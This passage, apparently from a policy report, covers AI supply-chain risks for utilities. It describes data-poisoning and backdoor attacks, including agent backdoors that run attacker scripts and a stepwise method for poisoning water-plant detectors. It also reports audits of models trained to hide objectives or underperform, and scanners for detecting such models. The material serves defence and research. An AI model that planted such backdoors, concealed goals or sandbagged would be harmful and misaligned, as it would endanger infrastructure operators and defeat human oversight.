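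On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 to only a few approved customers, at the government's request. A utility outside the United States should assume that it would get access late in such cases. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had taken a possible cut-off seriously before that weekend, and that no alternative was ready.

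Governments can also give orders to the user instead of the supplier. In February 2026 President Trump told all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The company had refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. In a later statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentioned reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. Holding the weights does not protect an operator from such an order, because the operator itself has to obey it.

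### Remote access in inverters and buses

A model on the operator's premises can still be connected to its maker through the equipment that contains it. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and that operators may not be able to tell which functions connect to outside systems. The best-known recent discoveries of such connections were in equipment without AI, but a maker could use the same kind of connection to replace a model.

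Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, and found communication devices that were not listed in the product documents. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A cellular link bypasses the firewall that utilities usually put between inverters and the manufacturer. The report relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found. It did not establish whether anyone had installed the radios deliberately, who had done so, or whether anyone had used them against a grid.

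Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, during a commercial dispute between two companies that sold them. The dispute and a supplier's remote access are enough to explain the case, without sabotage or a government order.

The evidence on buses is easier to assess because a named operator did the test itself. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, examined a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older Dutch one. It found that Yutong could reach each of its buses over the mobile network for software updates and diagnosis, and that this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, the manufacturer could therefore stop a bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not be updated over the air. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused its access, and it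 concluded that it could disconnect the buses from outside networks if necessary.

### What open weights leave unsolved

A downloaded model keeps whatever behaviour its developer trained into it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, measured some of this behaviour in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the US models did.

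The result on planted instructions matters most for a control-room assistant, because it reads contractors' reports and equipment logs. The result demonstrates a weakness that anybody can exploit, but it is not evidence that the developer hid a command for its own use, which is much harder to test for. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the figures are a poor guide to a model that an operator would download today. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so an operator may want to repeat the tests, which it can do because the weights are open.

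The other gaps concern support. Developers normally publish weights without promising to maintain them, so no one has to repair a flaw, warn users about it or provide urgent help at night. An operator that repairs the model itself needs people who can retrain it and test the result. A utility can buy this help, but the company providing it then becomes a supplier with access of its own. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give their models away to sell the services around them, and that customers become dependent on those services. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly warns that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would replace one foreign dependency with another.

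I would not put the two dependencies on a level, however.

A hosted service can stop suddenly, but a downloaded model becomes outdated over months after its developer stops maintaining it, so the operator has time to replace it.

### China's draft export controls

Many of the most capable open-weight models come from China, so Chinese policy affects whether operators elsewhere receive new versions. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that, until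 a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

The American order of June cut off a hosted service, whereas the Chinese draft would leave hosted services alone and restrict models that leave the supplier's computers. An operator that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it, because neither the developer nor the Chinese government has a technical way to recall the file. But the operator might not get the next version, or a fix that comes only with that version. A locally installed closed model from a Chinese supplier looks more exposed, since it isn't public and each installation abroad could need a licence.

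Chinese officials had discussed stricter measures earlier in the year. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a July Reuters report that the commerce ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) noted that President Xi had called for openness and for security and control in the same speech, and judged that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. After the draft appeared, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) that it signalled a possible shift away from open weights. A Straits Times commentary, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), read the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the flow of open models,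 but did not intend to do so now.

An operator can prepare for either outcome cheaply by storing its own verified copy of the weights, along with the inference runtime and the documents needed to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

### Operator control or supplier control

Cisco Talos argues that whoever depends on an AI system should decide what it may do, which it calls "operational sovereignty". It reasons that attackers can choose a model that refuses nothing, while defenders who use hosted models have to work around refusals and unannounced changes. Talos supports safeguards but says the organisation using the model should set them. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, argues more broadly that customers with open weights can control their data, evaluate the model themselves and run it where they need it. Cisco and Nvidia both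 stand to sell equipment to customers who follow this advice.

Talos admits that running a model privately is expensive, that hardware can take months to arrive, and that few security teams have the necessary specialists. It suggests two cheaper alternatives. An operator could use a hosted model for daily work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model of its own. Or utilities could jointly pay for a shared model, though they would have to agree on its rules, and in an attack on the whole sector they would all need it at once.

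The case for supplier control starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that users can often easily remove such a model's safeguards, and even Nvidia concedes in its letter that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. A supplier that hosts its model can watch for misuse, close an attacker's account and repair the model for every customer at once. After the Amazon report, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It has also promised to begin countermeasures immediately if someone uses a jailbreak to devastate, for example, a power grid. A small water utility with no AI specialists could not do any of this itself.

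The repair's new filter also blocked harmless requests more often in routine programming. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. When a supplier applies a repair for every customer at once, the change also reaches control rooms that use the model before anyone there has tested it.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the utility's own copy of a model with the copies other people use. The supplier's power to revoke access protects the utility from other people's use of the model, so developers should think hard before publishing dangerous capabilities. That protection gives a utility little reason to avoid a model that is already public, because attackers can download it whatever the utility does. The utility's own copy needs someone competent to repair it, and the utility needs to be able to test the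 repair before installing it. A locally installed model with a maintenance contract can meet both needs, whether its weights are open or closed. If the utility has to use a hosted model, it can limit the damage from a sudden change by giving the model only tasks that staff can do without it.

### What to demand from a supplier

CISA and its partners advise operators buying equipment or services that contain AI to seek contracts requiring the supplier to disclose the product's AI features, where its models come from and where they run. The supplier should also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. These disclosures would help an operator notice that a supposedly local pump monitor sends its readings to a cloud service. Finding an undocumented radio would still take a physical inspection.

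A data-use policy should specify whether the supplier may train models on operational data, where the data will stay, which communication paths they will take, and how the supplier will encrypt and store the data. The agencies also want suppliers that find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action to tell their customers. This goes further than the usual duty to disclose software vulnerabilities, because a model can give dangerous advice even if its code has no faults.

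Operators should also ask whether the product can work on their premises, or at least without constant access to the internet or the supplier's cloud. They should specify when AI features can be turned off, and keep control of the switch. For cloud services, the contract should assign responsibility for security, incident response and audits. The guidance's purchasing terms do not specifically include advance notice of changes to a hosted model or a minimum period before a version is retired, but an operator that uses an AI assistant in its control room would do well to add both.

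No contract would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because the supplier had to obey the order and had no warning either. The agencies' technical advice is more useful against that kind of event. They recommend that operators send data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving the system lasting access back in, and that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual work. An operator can test this fallback by switching the assistant off for a shift on a quiet day, with little warning to staff.

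## Influence through the training data

In a poisoning attack, an outside party places data in a training set so that the trained model misbehaves. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, and sometimes doesn't need access to the operator's or the supplier's computers either.

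### How poisoned data changes a model

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides a poisoning attack into four stages. The attacker first finds a way into the data collection, for example through a website that developers copy or a company that sells data. Next, the attacker writes or alters records so that they blend in with genuine ones. The model then learns the false pattern along with the true ones, because training adjusts the weights to fit whatever records are in the data. Once the model is in use, the attacker supplies the trigger or waits for it to occur.

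Some attackers only want to make the model worse in general, which ordinary tests catch because the scores fall. A backdoor is harder to notice because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. Neural networks also have enough spare capacity to memorise some unusual records without doing noticeably worse on anything else. An operator who suspects a backdoor can search the finished model for one, but how well the search works depends on the operator's access to the model.

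### Who can add to the data

Language models learn mostly from public web text, to which almost anyone can contribute. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web on which many developers rely, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

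0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore have to try nearly 190,000 random pages, or post about 6,300 comments if they chose only pages with comment sections. These estimates assume that every comment section accepts the comment, so logins and moderators would raise the numbers. Text planted in online advertisements did not reach the training data, because crawlers do not save it with the page text.

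Some datasets are even easier to alter because they consist of links. Anyone who takes over a linked web address can change what later users download. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of images and captions, at about $60.

A supplier may also pool data from its customers, for instance to train one pump monitor for fifty utilities. Each customer can then slightly influence a model that all the others use, and so can anyone who has broken into the least protected of them. A utility can inspect its own data but usually not the other customers' data. In federated learning, the participants keep their data and send the supplier only changes to the model. Zhao and colleagues note that a malicious participant can poison the shared model this way too, and that it is hard to identify them afterwards.

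Far fewer people can alter the operator's own sensor records, but many people and machines handle these records before training. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list historian exports, engineering workstations, alarm logs, staff annotations and automatic clean-up scripts as places where something can go wrong. This can also happen by accident. If an engineer marks the wrong hours for a past attack, the readings from that attack enter the archive as normal operation.

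### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of ordinary text followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

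The team then added the trigger to 300 test passages and measured how much less predictable the model's text became. On their scale, a rise of more than 50 means noticeably garbled text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words and word-pieces), and the models learned from about 20 tokens per parameter. For the largest model, that gives:

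- poisoned text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- all training text: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- poisoned share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but the backdoor worked about equally well. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier research, the largest model would have required around 155,000 documents of this length.

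A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance in a control room, but staff would notice at once and stop using it. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

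Their results on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset) may matter more to a utility, because it would use fine-tuning to adapt an open-weight model to its grid. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. A utility therefore can't rely on adding clean examples to dilute a contractor's poisoned ones.

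### A backdoor that survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both of the things that had been missing. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the same backdoor can serve different purposes later.

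The study tested two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request without any action by the attacker. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

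| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned documents behind these figures stated the rule in prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Documents written as a conversation between a user and a poisoned agent were much less effective, at 3.2% and 0% on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule from prose as if it were a fact, and that clean training in tool use does not correct it.

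Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Testing with the trigger right after the first stage of training would also have revealed little, because the backdoor became active only after the model had learned the format of a conversation.

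This backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish one. A 0.1% share of the training data was roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at these lower doses. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many a more useful backdoor would need.

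It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. The success rates in the table rise steeply with model size. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which poisoned models to favour particular public figures, found that more of its attacks worked on a 27-billion-parameter model than on smaller ones. But when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, while models with 709 million kept less than 15%. The planted behaviours differed, and all of these models are small by current standards.

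A utility's equivalent of the file path might be the name of a substation. An assistant that can only choose from a fixed list of grid tools cannot run a downloaded script, whatever its training data contained. A backdoor that made it use a permitted tool with a harmful setting would be harder to stop. However, Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, and whether behaviour that adapts to the situation can last as well is still an open question.

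### Detectors that retrain on their own readings

A water utility's attack detector learns from the plant's sensor data, so an attacker has to poison it through the sensors. Many operators retrain such detectors regularly because pumps wear and demand changes. Two early studies, released ten months apart in 2020, reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous poisoning is. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found autoencoder detectors hard to poison. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, succeeded with most of the attacks they tried.

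In both, the attacker knew the detector completely, including its weights, but could falsify only sensor readings, which went to the plant's controller as well as the detector. The attacker might want to report that a full tank was nearly empty, so that the pumps kept running and the tank overflowed. An unaltered detector would raise an alarm at such a reading, so the attacker first had to make the detector accept such readings as normal.

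The simpler of the two methods moves the readings towards the target in steps. If y is the last false signal that the detector accepted and yₐ is the signal the attacker eventually wants to send, the next attempt is

y + λ · (yₐ − y) / 2

where λ starts at 1. If this attempt would raise an alarm, the attacker reduces λ and tries a smaller step. If it wouldn't, the signal goes into the next round of training and the attacker continues from there. The other method uses gradients to calculate how each false signal will change the retrained weights. Both studies assumed that the operator retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, and both drew their attacks from recordings of a small water-treatment plant in Singapore.

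| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten recorded attacks | Seven of the ten, re-created on normal readings |
| Size of the false readings | Mostly far outside the range seen in training | At most the width of the normal range away from the true value |
| Signals the detector watched | Two, or four in some repeat tests | Three or four |
| Result | None hidden at full size; four hidden after the team shrank them | All seven hidden in at least one set-up |

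In the earlier study, adding two related signals prevented three of the four small successes. The fourth had needed no poisoning, because the false reading was already below the alarm threshold, and halving the threshold prevented it too.

The disagreement is more likely to come from the size of the false readings and the way each team reconstructed them than from the number of signals. In two of the attacks, both studies used detectors that watched the same four signals. The earlier study could not hide either attack from those detectors, while the later one hid both, with as few as one or two poisoned samples when the detector looked at short stretches of data. The recordings contain only what the attackers reported, not the true values, so Kravchik and Shabtai had to approximate the starting point. The later team tried similar reconstructions and rejected them because they would distort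 the experiment. Since the later team changed the size and the reconstruction together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

The later result should worry an operator more, because a competent attacker would choose a subtle false reading. It is still some way from a practical attack. Neither team tried its method in a running plant, and both said the calculations were too slow for that. On artificial signals, the attacker often needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, which leaves time for staff or a change in the process to disrupt the attack.

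### Contaminated archives and continual learning

More recently, Ozbek and colleagues studied 11 kinds of detector that an operator trains once from an archive. They trained the detectors on data from the same Singapore plant, after adding attack readings equal to 1% to 10% of the normal records. A detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it withstood the added readings. Detectors that judge a reading by its nearest neighbours in the data were affected most, because a planted attack reading gives later attacks a neighbour. Neural networks, including autoencoders, were moderately affected. Some older statistical methods stayed relatively stable, including principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many signals by a few common patterns.

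That does not guarantee protection against a deliberate attacker. Ozbek and colleagues did not tailor the contamination to any detector, and they cite earlier research in which training data crafted to mislead detectors distorted PCA detectors in particular. They also set the alarm thresholds on clean data, whereas in a real archive the same mistake could affect both the training data and the data used to set the thresholds.

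Some models learn continually, updating on each new batch of data instead of retraining from the beginning. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, showed that bad data in one update can prevent such a model from learning from a later, clean update. In their simplest attack, the model is trained on pictures of the digit 2 labelled as 9, and then has trouble learning real nines in a later update. Tests of the poisoned update may not reveal the damage, because it affects how the model learns data it has not yet seen.

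The result comes from over 4,480 simulations, all on small image benchmarks, so it is a warning about a type of system rather than a measurement of industrial ones. In a water plant, a comparable fault would be a detector that can't learn how a newly installed pump behaves, and engineers would probably blame the pump.

### What an outsider gains by reading the data

An outsider who can read training data can do harm without changing it. CISA and its partners single out engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists, operating sequences and the logic of safety systems. This data stays useful to attackers for years because plants seldom change their basic design. An attacker can learn from a diagram of the safety logic which conditions trigger a shutdown, and therefore which readings to falsify. Collecting such material in one place for an AI project also saves the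 attacker the work of gathering it.

A single pressure or flow reading quickly loses most of its value, but an archive stays useful because an attacker can train a model on it to forge readings. In one testbed, 5% of the normal readings were enough. A model's weights also retain statistical traces of process data after the archive is gone, though the agencies don't quantify how much an attacker could recover. A small detector would mostly reveal normal ranges and how signals move together. A language model fine-tuned on manuals and diagrams is a greater concern because it might repeat passages to anyone who asks.

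An operator can avoid much of this by keeping sensitive documents out of training and letting the assistant look them up when needed. Ordinary access rules then still apply, and the assistant can no longer retrieve a document once it is deleted. But attackers can then target the document store. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack that succeeded over 90% of the time with five malicious documents per targeted question.

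### Defences

Provenance records list where each batch of data came from, who handled it and what they changed. They do not prevent poisoning, but if it is discovered, the operator can use them to remove one contractor's data and retrain on the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the origin of web text as part of an agent's security, because later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. A utility that downloads an open-weight model usually gets no such records for the original training data, but it can keep them for its own fine-tuning examples.

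Digital signatures on datasets let an operator check that nobody has altered a file since the signer approved it. This protects an export from the historian on its way to training, but it doesn't help if a sensor was already sending false values, as in both of the 2020 studies.

Filtering works poorly on web text, because a few hundred poisoned documents that the filter misses may be enough to compromise a model. Poison written as ordinary prose is also hard to detect. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text, but Graf and colleagues found that this removed crude poison such as gibberish and preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Sensor data are easier to check, because they have to obey physical laws. The change in a tank's level must match what flowed in and out, and an attacker who controls only the level sensor cannot change the flow readings to match a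 false level.

Freezing the model, so that it never learns from new data, prevents attackers from influencing it through retraining. However, any poisoning from the initial training remains, and a frozen detector gradually goes out of date as the plant changes. Freezing has few drawbacks for a control-room assistant, since new procedures can go into the document store. Scheduled retraining with a review beforehand is probably the better compromise for the detector.

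The review has to do more than discard readings that raised an alarm, because gradual attacks are designed to stay below the alarm threshold. Engineers can compare new data with a fixed baseline from the plant's commissioning instead of last month's data, and check a few tank levels by hand. Before deploying the retrained detector, they can test it on a fixed set of simulated manipulations, such as a full tank reported as nearly empty. If it misses one that the detector caught last year, they should find out why. They should set the alarm threshold using trusted old data, since poisoned readings may raise a recalculated threshold.

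Kravchik and colleagues also tested changes to the detector. Halving the alarm threshold made many of the attacks fail, and on the plant's data the threshold could be cut to a quarter of its original value without false alarms. Giving the detector a longer window of readings also helped, and lowered its general accuracy (F1) only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. On artificial signals, they ran a short-window and a long-window detector together, and either could raise the alarm. To hide the larger of two test attacks, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the short-window detector alone, 5 against the long-window detector alone, and 62 against both together.

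### Publishing the training data

Publishing the training data can help an attacker poison the next version of a model, though not one that has already been trained. An attacker who knows which sites a developer uses can post there, and one who has the developer's filters can check in advance whether a planted text will pass. Graf and colleagues assumed an attacker who could run this check, since several developers publish their filtering tools.

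Published training data helps defenders because, if someone discovers a trigger in one model, anyone can search the data for it, find the documents that planted it and check which other models were trained on them. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first, while defenders can adapt their inspection afterwards. This advantage is smaller when nobody knows what to look for, because 250 documents are easy to overlook in 260 billion tokens.

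Publishing the training data is therefore worthwhile for the language model behind an assistant. The text came from the public web anyway, so secrecy hides little from an attacker, and many people have reason to examine it. The case for publishing a utility's sensor archive is weaker, because hardly anyone outside would search it for poisoned data and an attacker could use it to forge convincing readings. The utility can instead have an independent engineer examine the archive under a confidentiality agreement, which provides most of the benefit of outside review without giving attackers the data.

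## Checking a model for hidden behaviour, and the access this takes

An operator can search a finished model for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. Which methods it can use depends on whether it can only query the model, can also read the weights, or has the training data too. The table simplifies a scheme from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

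| Access | What a checker can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test questions; search for inputs that make the model misbehave | Studying the model separately from the filters around it |
| Queries and weights | Attack the model using its gradient; examine its internal activity; fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities | Finding out where a behaviour came from |
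| Weights, training data and development records | Search the data for poison; trace a fault to its source; review what the developer tested and repaired | Reading all of the data, if the model is large |

Queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Even if each of the water detector's 43 readings could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴³ combinations. A supplier that knows the test inputs can also train the model to respond correctly to those and leave the fault in place.

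A checker who has the weights can record the model's internal activity (the numbers the network computes between input and output) and look for patterns that appear only on suspicious inputs. A fine-tuning test trains the model briefly on a few examples to see whether it has an ability it never showed in ordinary use.

Tracing an output to its source usually requires access to the training data. If an assistant gives the wrong rating for an electrical transformer, a checker with the data can search for the figure and see whether it came from one planted page or from many pages written in good faith. To trace an output to documents the assistant looks up while answering, the operator only needs to keep a log of those documents.

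### Experiments with planted behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The experiment did not measure how often such investigations raise false alarms, because it did not include harmless models made to look suspicious.

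People who know the answer can't repeat such a game, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been given extra training not to admit it. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The tools that read or altered the suspect model's internal activity all did worse than this. One that pushed the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the model then reported faults it didn't have.

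These results weaken the case that a checker always needs the weights, but the best tool still required more than chat access. A supplier that hosts a model can restrict customers to the chat format, whereas an operator with its own copy can give it any text. Suppliers can also hide the model's written reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that query-only audits succeeded more often on models that mentioned their planted bias in that reasoning.

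False alarms were a serious problem in an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two partners. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked one team to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming in tests. Using queries and the models' internal activity, the team classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. It classified two correctly once it could also fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single worked example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

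### Scanning open weights for triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text 510 times under different settings. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

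The scanner then picks out strings that recur in this output and tests each one as a possible trigger x. It places x in front of several ordinary prompts p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A measures how much the model draws on x while it processes the rest of the prompt, which is little for a real trigger because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately. H is mainly the unpredictability of the output, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger tends to make all three small. The scanner keeps the ten strings with the lowest L and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

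| Model | Planted behaviour | Poisoned copies | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models that others had poisoned | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure program code | 3 | 3 |
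| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure program code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Two earlier scanners did worse on the same poisoned models than their developers had reported.

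All 47 poisoned models used one of two fixed triggers, and all acquired their backdoor through fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor in the original training data, where a model may memorise the poison less exactly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it can't examine a closed model reached over a network. A grid assistant that chose a subtly harmful setting would be closer to the insecure-code cases, and there were only six of those.

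A second approach compares the suspect model with a clean public model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts contained no triggers, so the clean model did not learn the hidden behaviour. When the researchers ran both models on a wider set of prompts, the models' internal activity differed most at or near the trigger.

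One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7 above. The gap was much smaller, 7.0 against 3.7, for a trigger that required the user both to claim a link to the federal government and to ask for a policy position. The method found one backdoor even though the model had memorised little of it, so it could complement Microsoft's scanner. However, the researchers had chosen a few topics in the wider set because they were close to the triggers. Someone checking a grid assistant should therefore include the names of local substations and equipment in their own set.

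The newest method uses only the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it to identify part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger did not rank first overall.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a way to check a model without access to its weights, by feeding its answers back to it as new questions. Across six fine-tuned models, this exposed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, and it raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If every round were independent and had the same odds, 100 rounds would have about an 89% chance of exposing a backdoor and about a 16% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model. But the rates varied by model. On Qwen-3, 7% of rounds succeeded,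 and both false alarms came from Llama 3.2. Repeating one prompt instead exposed a trigger in only 0.83% of rounds, with no false alarms in 1,200.

Searches for triggers also turn up strings that would break a model's safeguards even if no one had poisoned it. *ToxScreen* (2026) had this problem when it tried a model's whole vocabulary as possible triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concluded that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor itself.

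An operator has the advantage of knowing which actions it fears most, such as a command to open a breaker. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the circumstances that trigger it. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Better scanners will not solve the whole problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer.

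The first construction works on any model, against a customer who can only query it. The contractor adds a routine that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. When the routine finds one, it overrides the model's output. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. A customer with the weights could not find a working trigger either, but might notice the routine, because this construction does not hide it.

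The second result applies even if the customer has the weights and the training data. The contractor runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. To trigger the backdoor, an attacker adds a secret key k to the input:

x′ = x + k

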